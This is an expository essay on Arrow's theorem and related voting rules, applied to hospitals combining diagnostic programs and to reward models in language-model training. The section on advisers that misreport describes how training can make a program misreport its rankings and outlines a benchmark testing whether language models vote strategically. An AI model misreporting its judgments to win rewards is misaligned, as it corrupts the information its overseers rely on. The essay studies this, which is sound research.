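Michael Morreau replied that some criteria are rigid. If one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so it makes no sense to require a rule that could handle the reverse ranking. Susan Hurley had made a similar point about moral criteria in 1985, arguing that a criterion's rankings are fixed, whereas a person's can change. Accuracy is different, because other data would have favoured other theories. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted most of this and admitted that he had overlooked it. But he pointed out that the impossibility does not require an unrestricted domain. To remove the threat, Morreau would have to show that some rule meets the other conditions on the smaller domain. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, had himself noted that variants of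 the theorem for "rich" domains still constrain the choice of theories.

Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If there are two criteria, one with a fixed ranking and one that can rank the options in any order, and there are no ties, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Under these rules, one criterion alone decides at least one pair among any three options. Such a rule may be of little use. Suppose a hospital's cost ranking always puts waiting first, the drug second and surgery last, while a survival program can rank them in any order. A rule that always puts surgery last and orders the other two by survival meets the conditions. It always produces a ranking, and the order of each pair depends only on how the two advisers rank that pair. It never contradicts a unanimous verdict, because the cost ranking never puts surgery above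 anything. Neither adviser is a dictator, since survival overrides cost on the drug and waiting, and cost overrides survival on surgery. Yet the rule would never recommend surgery, even to patients for whom it offered the best chance of survival.

Morreau's argument is therefore relevant to a hospital that includes a price list among its advisers, though it does not solve the hospital's problem. It applies much less to a panel of diagnostic programs, whose rankings depend on test results that could have come out differently. Even for a single patient, the hospital has to be ready for whatever rankings the programs produce from the test results. The single-patient case matters because Arrow's theorem holds the options fixed, and surgery for one patient is, strictly speaking, a different option from surgery for another.

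Engineers have had a parallel dispute, in which criteria such as weight, stiffness and price take the place of voters. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, argued that the theorem has only indirect application to design, because engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference and social choice cannot. An engineer who would accept another 200 grams for a 10% stiffer part has used information that no ranking contains. The opposing view is that the theorem applies in full, because the usual ways of obtaining such comparisons are circular. If an analyst finds the exchange rate between weight and stiffness by asking which complete designs the engineer prefers, the engineer must already have the overall ranking that the analyst is trying to construct.

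This objection is right about where the numbers often come from, but they can still be useful. An engineer who is sure about a few simple trade-offs but unsure about forty complete designs can use the trade-offs to evaluate the designs. A hospital that receives only a ranked list from each of three suppliers has no exchange rates, so the theorem applies directly. Researchers still dispute how often comparable scores are available. Okasha and his critic Jacob Stegenga agree that they are available for some scientific choices and not for others, and Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026) has reopened the question for criteria that use grades.

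### Following one adviser

Arrow's ban on dictators needs little defence when the voters are people. It also matters when a developer combines people's judgments to decide how a model should behave. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes that task as finding fair principles for including people's different values. Programs have no claim to fair inclusion, so if one is much better than the rest, the hospital wrongs nobody by always following it.

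Following the best program can also be more accurate than a vote. Suppose three independent programs answer a question with two possible answers, and they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker programs sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. If the programs are instead right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than the best program. Whether a dictator is harmful therefore depends partly on how much more accurate it is than the others.

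The better argument against a dictator is that depending on one source is dangerous. A hospital that always follows Program 1 repeats all of its mistakes, including any introduced by a faulty update, and the other programs can no longer correct them. The hospital may also be wrong about which program is best. Okasha discusses a scientific version of this problem, in which a strict empiricist makes fit with the data a dictator and uses simplicity only to break ties. A theory that fits noisy data perfectly also fits the noise, so it may predict new cases badly. Similarly, the program with the best record on last year's patients may be fitted to the peculiarities of those patients, and a program with the best average may still be the worst for children.

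A dictator in Arrow's sense seems less objectionable in a recommender system than in an election. Collaborative filtering predicts which films or books a user will like from other users' ratings. In 2000, the computer scientists David Pennock, Eric Horvitz and C. Lee Giles treated it as a problem of combining preferences, with the other users as voters and the films or books as options. They showed that conditions modelled on Arrow's leave only rules under which a single other user's ratings determine the predicted order. The system can pick a different user for each person it serves, so no single user determines everyone's recommendations. The weakness of such a rule is its accuracy, since one user's ratings are a noisy guide to another's taste, and averaging several users' ratings would reduce the noise.

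Andersen, Borgs and colleagues later extended this approach to systems that pass recommendations through a network of people who trust each other. They proposed five natural axioms for these systems and proved that no system can satisfy all five. As with Arrow's theorem, the designer has to choose which axiom to give up.

Even weak Pareto, which Okasha calls undeniable for scientific criteria, is open to question when advisers have separate evidence. Suppose two programs start from the same records, which make a viral infection four times as likely as a bacterial one. Each program then uses the result of a different test, and each result is three times as probable if the infection is bacterial. Each program still ranks "viral" first, by odds of 4 to 3. But if the tests are independent, a doctor who combined both results with the records would get odds of 9 to 4 in favour of "bacterial". The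 unanimous ranking is therefore the wrong one to adopt, even though each program's ranking is correct given its own evidence. A rule that uses only rankings cannot detect this, so it should still follow a unanimous panel. The hospital would do better to collect the probabilities or the test results themselves.

### When the list of options changes

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is most valuable when somebody can add or withdraw options. Suppose five programs compare surgery with a drug, and three rank surgery higher. Surgery wins under both Borda's rule and majority rule. Now the drug's supplier adds a second, slightly worse version, which every program ranks just below the original. The original drug now wins under Borda's rule, although no program has changed its ranking of surgery against that drug.

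| Programs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Three | Surgery > drug > worse version |
| Two | Drug > worse version > surgery |

With Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points, the drug now gets 7 points, surgery 6 and the worse version 2. The drug wins because of a product that no program recommends, and if the pharmacy runs out of that product, surgery wins again. Arrow's condition concerns a fixed list of options, but a rule that orders surgery and the drug only by how the programs order those two, such as pairwise majority, gives the same result for that pair whether or not the third product is on the list. This protection matters whenever interested parties supply the options, as when a company's software ranks bids from suppliers who can submit as many as they like.

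The case for giving up the condition is stronger if the hospital fixes the list itself. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a weaker requirement that Borda's rule meets. The winner cannot switch from one option to another if every adviser keeps the two in the same order, with the same number of options between them. The rule may then use how far apart an adviser ranks two options, as well as which one it ranks higher. A program that puts seven treatments between surgery and the drug has probably found a larger difference than a program that puts them side by side, provided nobody has padded the list.

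An adviser's ranking of a third option can also provide information about the adviser. If a program ranks an obviously dangerous treatment first, the doctor has reason to suspect a fault and trust the program less when it compares other treatments. A rule that satisfies independence cannot make this adjustment, because the dangerous treatment's ranking would then affect how the rule orders two other treatments. Collaborative filtering uses the same kind of inference when it gives more weight to users who agreed with someone about other films. This breaks independence whenever a change in those ratings alters the order of two new films, but it is hard to see how the system could otherwise find people with similar tastes.

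Engineers disagree about how much the loss of independence matters. Some have used Arrow's theorem to cast doubt on every method built on pairwise comparisons, including the Borda count. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) accepted that the theoretical consequences are devastating but doubted that the practical ones are. The example of the drug and its worse version suggests that how much the loss matters depends mostly on who controls the list of options. Duplicates pose little risk when an engineer compares four designs of her own.

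### Advisers that misreport

A voter can also gain under Borda's rule by lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks A > B > C > D and two others rank B > A > C > D. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to rank B last, B falls to 9 points and A wins. Borda is said to have answered indignantly that his scheme was meant for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that such cases are a reason to keep independence, because voting methods without it are grossly open to manipulation.

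The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), applies to every rule that picks a single winner from three or more options without using chance. If every option can win in some profile of rankings, and no voter's favourite always wins, then in at least one profile some voter gets a better result by misreporting. Like Arrow's theorem, it assumes that voters may rank the options in any way. It does not show how often voters can gain by misreporting.

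Single-peaked rankings also make it possible to combine recommendations without rewarding misreporting. Suppose each program reports its favourite dose and the hospital takes the median. A program whose favourite lies below the median can change the result only by reporting a dose above the median, which can only push the result up, further from its favourite. Similarly, a program whose favourite lies above the median can only push the result down. Accurate reporting therefore always does at least as well as misreporting. Taking the average instead can reward misreporting. If the accurate reports are 20, 30 and 70 mg, the average is 40 mg, but the third program could raise it to its favourite, 70 mg, by reporting 160 mg.

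A diagnostic program that simply outputs its best estimate has no incentive to misreport its ranking. An incentive arises if a supplier earns a fee each time the hospital chooses the treatment its program ranked first, or if developers train a program by rewarding it when its first choice is adopted. In the second case, misreporting can arise without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever outputs earn the reward.

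Neural networks can learn to manipulate votes. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study in which Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes on eight voting methods, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Manipulation was comparatively easy under Borda's rule and comparatively hard under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes.

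There is much less evidence about language models. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a test in which a model receives a preference ranking, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule, and then casts its vote. A separate program tries every ballot the model could have cast to determine whether lying would have produced a better outcome under that ranking and whether the model found the best lie. The full design runs 600 elections with each of four models under each of four kinds of prompt, for a total of 9,600 responses. Some prompts ask for a sincere vote and others for a strategic one, which helps to separate a model's ability to manipulate from its tendency to do so unasked. But the paper reports only baseline scores and no language model results, so how often these models would vote strategically in this test is still unknown.

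The test also shows the model every other ballot, which a hospital doesn't have to do. It could collect all the rankings before revealing any, so that no program could adjust its ranking to the others. That would remove the easiest opportunities for manipulation, but not all of them, because the networks that learned to manipulate Borda's rule had only limited information about the other votes.

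## Weighted votes, scores and rules that break cycles

A hospital that trusts some of its programs more than others can give them unequal votes. Under weighted majority, X ranks above Y when the advisers who prefer X have more total weight than the advisers who prefer Y. Suppose the three programs rank the treatments in the same circle as before, with these weights:

| Program | Weight | Ranking |
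|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.40 | A > B > C |
| Program 2 | 0.35 | B > C > A |
| Program 3 | 0.25 | C > A > B |

A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35, B beats C by 0.75 to 0.25, and C beats A by 0.60 to 0.40, so the cycle remains.

In fact, these weights change nothing. Any two of the three programs hold more than half the weight, so any two outvote the third, just as they did with one vote each. The same is true of any three weights below one half. On larger panels, unequal weights do change some results, but Arrow's theorem still applies, so without a dictator some profile will produce no ranking. An adviser is a dictator under this rule exactly when it has more than half the weight. (Even that guarantees a ranking only while the dictator's own ranking is strict. If the dictator ties all the options, the other advisers decide, and they can form a cycle of their own.)

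### Giving up the weakest majority

Weights are still useful because they make the majorities unequal. Condorcet's advice to give up the smallest majority didn't help when every majority was two to one. With weights, the smallest is C over A, at 0.60. Three well-known rules turn his advice into a procedure.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A. The resulting ranking is A > B > C.

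Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is 0.60 (against C), B's is 0.65 (against A) and C's is 0.75 (against B), so A wins.

Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, scores every ranking by adding up the weight that agrees with it on each pair. The ranking A > B > C gets 0.65 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.40 for A over C, for a total of 1.80.

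| Ranking | Kemeny score |
|---|---|
| A > B > C | 1.80 |
| B > C > A | 1.70 |
| C > A > B | 1.50 |
| B > A > C | 1.50 |
| A > C > B | 1.30 |
| C > B > A | 1.20 |

The highest score wins, so Kemeny's rule also returns A > B > C.

With three options, the three rules always agree, apart from ties, because each discards the smallest majority in the cycle. With four options they can differ. Suppose the hospital adds a treatment D, which Program 1 ranks first and the other two programs rank last. A, B and C each beat D by 0.60 to 0.40. Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule both put D last. Under minimax, D ties with A for first place, even though D loses three times and A only once, because minimax compares only each option's worst defeat, which is 0.60 for both.

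Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, describe a rule that deletes majorities from smallest to largest, deleting those of equal size together, until no cycle is left. It then returns any ranking that fits the rest. They prove that no rule can make the largest overruled majority smaller, but this guarantee doesn't protect the smaller majorities. In the example with D, the rule deletes all four majorities of 0.60, three of which are against D, and may then put D first. Ranked pairs avoids this because it rejects a majority only if it conflicts with those already accepted.

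These differences may matter little when there is plenty of data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to the results of 20 language models on four sets of 30 olympiad-style mathematics questions, with 80 attempts at each question, and compared each method's ranking with the ranking by average accuracy. On a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, the average agreement was between 0.93 and 0.95, and at least 19 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly on every set. Variants of minimax were among the few methods that differed most from it, probably because minimax uses only one comparison per option. A hospital with three rankings of three treatments has far less data, so it has less reason to expect the rules to agree.

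All of these rules violate independence. In the three-treatment example, they rank A above C, although C beats A by 0.60 to 0.40. If every program moved B to the bottom of its ranking and kept A and C in the same order, C would win under every rule. The choice between A and C therefore depends on where the programs rank B, which wins in neither case.

Kemeny's rule can also be slow on long lists, because the number of possible rankings grows very fast and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this complexity may have a benefit, since experiments by Harrison and McDaniel suggest that voters find the rule hard to manipulate.

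### Kemeny's rule as an estimate

Young gave a statistical argument for Kemeny's rule, based on Condorcet's idea that votes are evidence. He assumed that there is one true ranking, that each adviser orders any given pair correctly with the same probability *p*, above one half, and that all errors are independent. If a given ranking is the true one, the probability of the advisers' judgments is a product with a factor of *p* for each judgment that agrees with it and 1 − *p* for each that disagrees. Because the number of judgments is fixed and *p* is larger than 1 − *p*, the judgments are most probable under the ranking that agrees with the most of them, which is the Kemeny ranking.

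(An adviser that errs on each pair independently would sometimes give circular judgments, whereas real programs submit rankings. Limiting the model to rankings doesn't change which candidate is most likely.)

If the advisers differ in accuracy, the same argument gives each one a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. Suppose the three programs order 69%, 67% and 62% of pairs correctly. Their log-odds are about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, proportional to the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Kemeny's rule therefore gives the most likely ranking, A > B > C.

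However, the most likely ranking can still be more likely wrong than right. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, A > B > C now has a probability of only 28%, against 23% for B > C > A. Adding the probabilities of the two rankings that put A first gives A about a 38% chance of being the best treatment, and B's chance is almost exactly the same. If the programs were less accurate, with log-odds half as large (about 60%, 59% and 56% of pairs correct), A > B > C would still be the most likely ranking, but B would be slightly more likely than A to be the best treatment. A hospital that needs only one treatment should therefore calculate each treatment's chance of being best instead of choosing the one at the top of the most likely ranking.

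None of this applies if there is no true ranking. If one program ranks by survival, another by comfort and a third by cost, their disagreements are not errors that a noise model could describe. Kemeny's rule still returns the ranking that disagrees least with the programs, which may be a sensible compromise, but it has no statistical advantage over other compromises. The weights now express how much survival, comfort and cost matter, so they cannot be set from records of past accuracy.

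### Borda's rule and the distance between options

With the same weights, Borda's rule chooses B, whereas ranked pairs, minimax and Kemeny's rule all choose A. Multiplying Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points by each program's weight gives A 1.05, B 1.10 and C 0.85. The results differ because Program 2 puts B two places above A. Borda's rule counts that as twice as much as a lead of one place, but the majority vote between A and B counts each program's weight once, however large the lead.

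The same thing happens without a cycle, as in the earlier example of surgery (A), a drug (B) and a slightly worse version of the drug (C). Three of the five advisers ranked A > B > C and two ranked B > C > A. B won under Borda's rule by 7 points to 6, although A beat it by three votes to two. B seemed to win only because C happened to be on the list.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that such a result can be reasonable. The two advisers who prefer B put another option between B and A, which suggests they see a large gap. The three who prefer A put it directly above B, which suggests a smaller one. Suppose an adviser's underlying scores for three options are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The highest, middle and lowest scores then average 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, so the expected gap between first and third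 is twice the gap between neighbours. Maskin shows that the expected gap is larger whenever a third option lies in between, as long as nobody can tell the options apart in advance.

Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's independence with the weaker condition described earlier, under which the order of two options may also depend on how many others each adviser puts between them. He proves that Borda's rule is the only rule that meets this condition together with an unrestricted domain, May's anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness (extended to more than two options), and two further requirements. One is continuity, which stops the result from jumping without passing through a tie. The other is that if several separate groups produce the same strict ranking, the option at the top must also win when the groups vote together. He points out that nearly all familiar rules meet all of these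 conditions except the weakened independence condition.

The hospital's unweighted profile shows where Borda's equal steps come from:

1. Programs 1 and 3 each put A one place above B, and Program 2 puts B two places above A.
2. If the rule placed A above B here, neutrality and anonymity would force it to place B above C and C above A as well, because relabelling the treatments turns the profile into itself with the programs in a different order. That would be a cycle. The same argument rules out placing B above A, so A and B must tie.
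3. By the weakened independence condition, they must also tie in every other profile with the same gaps between A and B.

Two leads of one place therefore cancel exactly one lead of two places, as they do under Borda's rule. If an adviser then moves one of the two options up, positive responsiveness breaks the tie. Maskin needs his other two requirements to extend the argument to all profiles.

The theorem doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. Maskin says that his condition rules out spoilers, options that make a similar rival lose by taking first places from it. Borda's rule avoids this defect of plurality. But his definition of a spoiler doesn't cover the second drug in the earlier example, which helped the first by sitting between it and surgery in two of the rankings. His inference about gaps also fails in such a case, because an adviser that ranks a near-copy of the drug between the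 drug and surgery reveals nothing about how far apart it thinks the drug and surgery are.

Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, but here there are only three diagnostic programs. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in the voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much. Other ways to weaken independence lead to other rules. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines a different weakening with five widely accepted conditions and arrives at a method called Split Cycle, which discards the smallest majority in each cycle. With the weights above, Split Cycle would leave A undefeated, while Borda's rule picks B. The choice between the two depends on whether the hospital thinks that places in a ranking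 show how far apart the options are.

There is some evidence that Borda's rule breaks Arrow's conditions only mildly. Sana and colleagues used 1,070 Scottish local elections to compare Borda's rule with plurality, with rules that give one point to each voter's top two or top three candidates, and with the single transferable vote, a form of instant-runoff voting for several seats. They measured how much each rule's ranking changed when they removed a candidate, and how well it respected majorities. Borda most often scored highest on both measures. In one Renfrewshire ward, removing a candidate changed the Borda ranking by 7% of a complete reversal on average, compared with 20% for the plurality ranking. The comparison did not include Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs or minimax, so it does not show that Borda's rule is the best way to resolve a cycle.

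### Reward models as Borda's rule

Developers of language models may be using something close to Borda's rule without having chosen it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a number called its reward, and adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The usual method for training the reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with reward *r* beats one with reward *s* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*s* − *r*)). The method chooses the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable.

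Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree for reasons the reward model cannot observe, such as their income or values, the trained model ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to the other responses.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting rewards, a small change to any one reward cannot improve the fit, which implies that each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A response's predicted average win rate rises with its reward, so a response with a higher actual average win rate must have a higher reward.

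The five advisers above can serve as annotators. Three rank the responses A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A, and they compare every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. If C's reward is 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do. The fit matches the averages exactly, but it gets the majority between A and B wrong. (A single number per response could not represent a cycle either.)

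Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's choice before training. This step looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority. In the example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins. On a three-way cycle, Copeland's rule gives a tie because each option beats one other.

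These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. They also depend on which pairs the annotators see, and *Aggregation* warns that the link to Borda's rule can fail if a company shows some kinds of response more often than others. The chapter also says the Bradley–Terry model must describe the annotators correctly, but the proof does not need this. In the example, the model clearly describes them incorrectly, and the rewards still follow the Borda order.

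Borda's sensitivity to duplicates carries over too, and it may be a larger problem here than in elections because language models generate the candidate responses, often as many versions of a few answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rewards can then depend on how many paraphrases of each answer were in the sample. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that changing the weights of the comparisons used to train a reward model can make its rewards respect unanimous preferences and follow pairwise majorities.

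Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about strong preferences. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by fifty units each. The average gain is 9.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer without the information, so the reward model learns to leave it out. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers correctly by average benefit. More annotators would not solve this, because the comparisons don't include the sizes of the gains and losses.

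Their experiment treats two criteria much as the hospital treats survival and cost. In a public dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined one for 25.1%. A version that estimated a range of possible rewards for each response and used the low end as its score reduced the figure to 13.4%, with only a small loss in accuracy on helpfulness. When a safety criterion conflicts with a usefulness criterion, averaging over both may be the wrong aim, even if the training does it well.

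An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine-learning systems already combine preferences by some rule, often without anyone checking whether the rule is good.

### Weights from accuracy

The right weights are easiest to find for a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Suppose the advisers err independently, adviser *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ whichever answer is correct, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each "yes" from adviser *i* multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), and each "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

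log-odds of "yes" = Σ *v*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)), where *v*ᵢ is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

"Yes" is the more probable answer when the sum is positive, so the most accurate rule is a weighted majority with weights ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

These weights explain the results for the two panels in the previous section. For programs that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The weaker two can never outvote the best one, so the best weighted vote makes it a dictator, which is why following it (90%) beat an equal vote (79.2%). It would take six 60% programs voting together to overrule the 90% program. For programs that are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two outweigh the third, so the best weighted vote is an ordinary majority.

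An adviser that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its "no" is evidence for "yes". If one answer is more likely beforehand, its log-odds enter the sum like another vote. A test that detects nearly every infection but often raises false alarms needs two weights, one for a positive result and one for a negative result.

The formula needs reliable estimates of each program's accuracy. A program that got all ten of its test cases right would have infinite weight, although ten cases are too few to show that it never errs. A common precaution is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an accuracy of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40. Shared errors are harder to correct. If the two 70% programs in the second panel were copies, they would still have a combined weight of 1.69 and outvote the 80% program,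 although they provide no more information than one of them alone. The hospital would then be right only 70% of the time and would do better to follow the 80% program.

If votes express preferences, their weights should reflect the voters' stakes rather than their accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, in a choice between two options, the weighted majority gives the greatest total benefit if each voter's weight is proportional to how much the voter stands to gain or lose. In the Pell Grant example, each low-income student would get fifty times the weight of each high-income student, and the information would win. Stakes are hard to measure because every voter has a reason to exaggerate them.

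### Adding up scores

Arrow's theorem does not apply to scores that mean the same thing for every adviser, and the simplest way to combine such scores is to add them. The totals always rank the options, and the order of A and B depends only on the advisers' scores for A and B. If every adviser gives A a higher score than B, A's total is higher. No single adviser decides every case. Addition therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for scores.

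However, Sen's condition that the advisers' scores be comparable is easy to violate. Suppose the three programs score the treatments out of 10, matching their circular rankings. The last three rows of the table show the totals with Program 3's scores unchanged, doubled, and multiplied by ten.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Program 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
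| Total | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Total, Program 3 doubled | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Total, Program 3 times ten | 61 | 54 | 98 |

B wins at first. If Program 3's supplier changes the scale to 0–20, C wins, although the program's assessment of the treatments has not changed. With a scale of 0–100, the totals follow Program 3's own ranking, C > A > B, so the unit of a score works like a weight. Changing the zero point does not affect the ranking, because adding 5 to all of Program 3's scores raises every total by 5. The programs therefore need a common unit but not a common zero. A rule that ranks each treatment by its lowest score from any program instead requires comparable levels, so that a 4 from one program is worse than a 5 from another.

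An engineer may try to repair mismatched scales by rescaling each program's scores so that its worst treatment gets 0 and its best gets 1. With the original scores, this gives totals of 1.20 for A, 1.63 for B and 1.83 for C, so C wins. If A becomes unavailable and the engineer rescales the remaining scores, Programs 1 and 2 each give B a 1 and C a 0, and Program 3 does the reverse, so B wins by 2 to 1. Removing the last-placed treatment has reversed the order of the other two. Without rescaling, the totals for B and C would have stayed at 18 and 17. Rescaling brings back the violation of independence that scores were supposed to avoid, because each program's unit now depends on the list of options.

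Maskin gives two reasons for voting with rankings instead of scores. First, an experimenter can check a person's ranking of two options by offering the choice, but no known experiment measures how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Second, scores encourage more misreporting, since a voter can gain by exaggerating even when there are only two options. The first reason is much weaker for programs that predict outcomes. If a program gives 70% as the chance of survival, the hospital can look up past patients with that forecast and count how many survived. Survival probabilities that pass this check have a common unit, so the hospital can average them. The second reason still applies if a supplier earns more when the hospital chooses its product.

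## Veto and supermajority rules

A quota rule places X above Y only if at least k of the n advisers do. The strictest quota is unanimity, which gives every adviser a veto. In the hospital's circular profile, Program 1 ranks surgery above waiting, Program 2 ranks the drug above surgery, and Program 3 ranks waiting above the drug, but in each case the other two programs rank the pair the opposite way. Unanimity therefore avoids the circle only because it ranks none of the pairs, which leaves the doctor without advice.

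### The default decides

If the programs disagree under a unanimity rule, the patient gets the default option. If the default is to do nothing, the patient waits, although two of the three programs rank the drug above waiting. Waiting is Program 3's first choice, and no other program supports it. If the patient already takes the drug and the hospital continues current treatment by default, the result is Program 2's first choice. If the surgeons have already booked the operation, the result is Program 1's first choice. Whoever sets the default under unanimity therefore has the same power over the result as whoever set the order of the comparisons under pairwise majority.

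The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat pairs of options that unanimity doesn't settle. The Pareto dominance rule leaves them unranked, so its verdicts are transitive but often incomplete. The Pareto extension rule ties them, so its verdicts are complete but often not transitive. In software, a routine that finds a tie may return the first option on the list, whereas a missing verdict gives the programmer a reason to have the routine call the doctor.

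### Oligarchies

A reasonable ranking can contain ties that are not transitive. A doctor may have no preference between 30 and 31 mg of a drug, or between 31 and 32 mg, and so on up the scale, yet clearly prefer 30 mg to 60 mg. Arrow defended transitivity by appealing to path independence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that path independence requires only strict preferences to be transitive.

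Frederic Schick proposed dropping transitive ties as a way out of Arrow's theorem. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, showed that this leads to a result he considered just as embarrassing, which he had first proved in 1969. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule accepts every profile, orders or ties every pair, keeps its strict verdicts transitive, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence. Then some group of advisers, the oligarchy, has two powers:

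- If all its members rank X above Y, so does the collective result.
- If any one member ranks X above Y, the collective result does not place Y above X.

A dictator is an oligarchy of one. Unanimity, with open pairs tied, makes the whole panel the oligarchy.

The reason lies in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Its spreading step combines only strict verdicts, so it still works. Its shrinking step fails, because a tie between A and B no longer puts A above C when B is above C. But the overlap of two decisive groups, G and H, is still decisive:

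1. Let advisers in both groups rank A > B > C, those only in G rank C > A > B, those only in H rank B > C > A, and everyone else rank C > B > A.
2. All of G ranks A above B and all of H ranks B above C, so the collective result does both. It therefore places A above C.
3. Only the advisers in both groups rank A above C. They have won against everyone else, so by spreading they are decisive. (If the groups did not overlap, every adviser would rank C above A, and weak Pareto would rule out this result.)

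One smallest decisive group, the oligarchy, therefore lies inside all the others. Each of its members has a veto. Suppose a member ranks X above Y but the collective result places Y above X. If no adviser ties the two, the advisers who rank Y above X have won against everyone else, so they are decisive. That is impossible, because every decisive group contains the whole oligarchy and this one lacks a member. (The proof needs one more step if some advisers tie X and Y.) Under majority rule among three programs, step 1 gives the hospital's cycle when G is Programs 1 and 3 and H is Programs 1 and 2.

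In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) calls such an oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory". A small oligarchy ignores most of the panel whenever the oligarchs agree, and a large one often deadlocks. Ignoring a program wrongs nobody, though, and a hospital may well want its drug-safety checker to have a veto. But an oligarch can veto a ranking in either direction, so the checker could also stop the panel from ranking waiting above surgery.

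A one-way veto is more useful, but it can produce a cycle again. Suppose surgery or the drug ranks above waiting only if all three programs rank it there, and below waiting otherwise, while a majority decides between surgery and the drug. Program 1 ranks drug > waiting > surgery, and the other two rank surgery > drug > waiting. The combined ranking then puts the drug above waiting by unanimity, waiting above surgery by Program 1's veto, and surgery above the drug by majority.

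The hospital can avoid this problem by first discarding every treatment that fails against waiting and then voting on the rest, which selects the drug. This procedure violates independence, because the choice between surgery and the drug now depends on where Program 1 ranks waiting. That seems a minor drawback here, since surgery failed a safety test that the drug passed. Some access-control software has a similar one-way veto, in which a single rule denying a request overrides any number of rules permitting it.

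### Ruling out cycles only

A still weaker requirement is that the strict verdicts never form a cycle. They need not be transitive, so a rule may place A above B and B above C but tie A with C. The absence of cycles guarantees an unbeaten option in any finite list. If every option were beaten by another, a chain of defeats would eventually lead back to an earlier option, completing a cycle.

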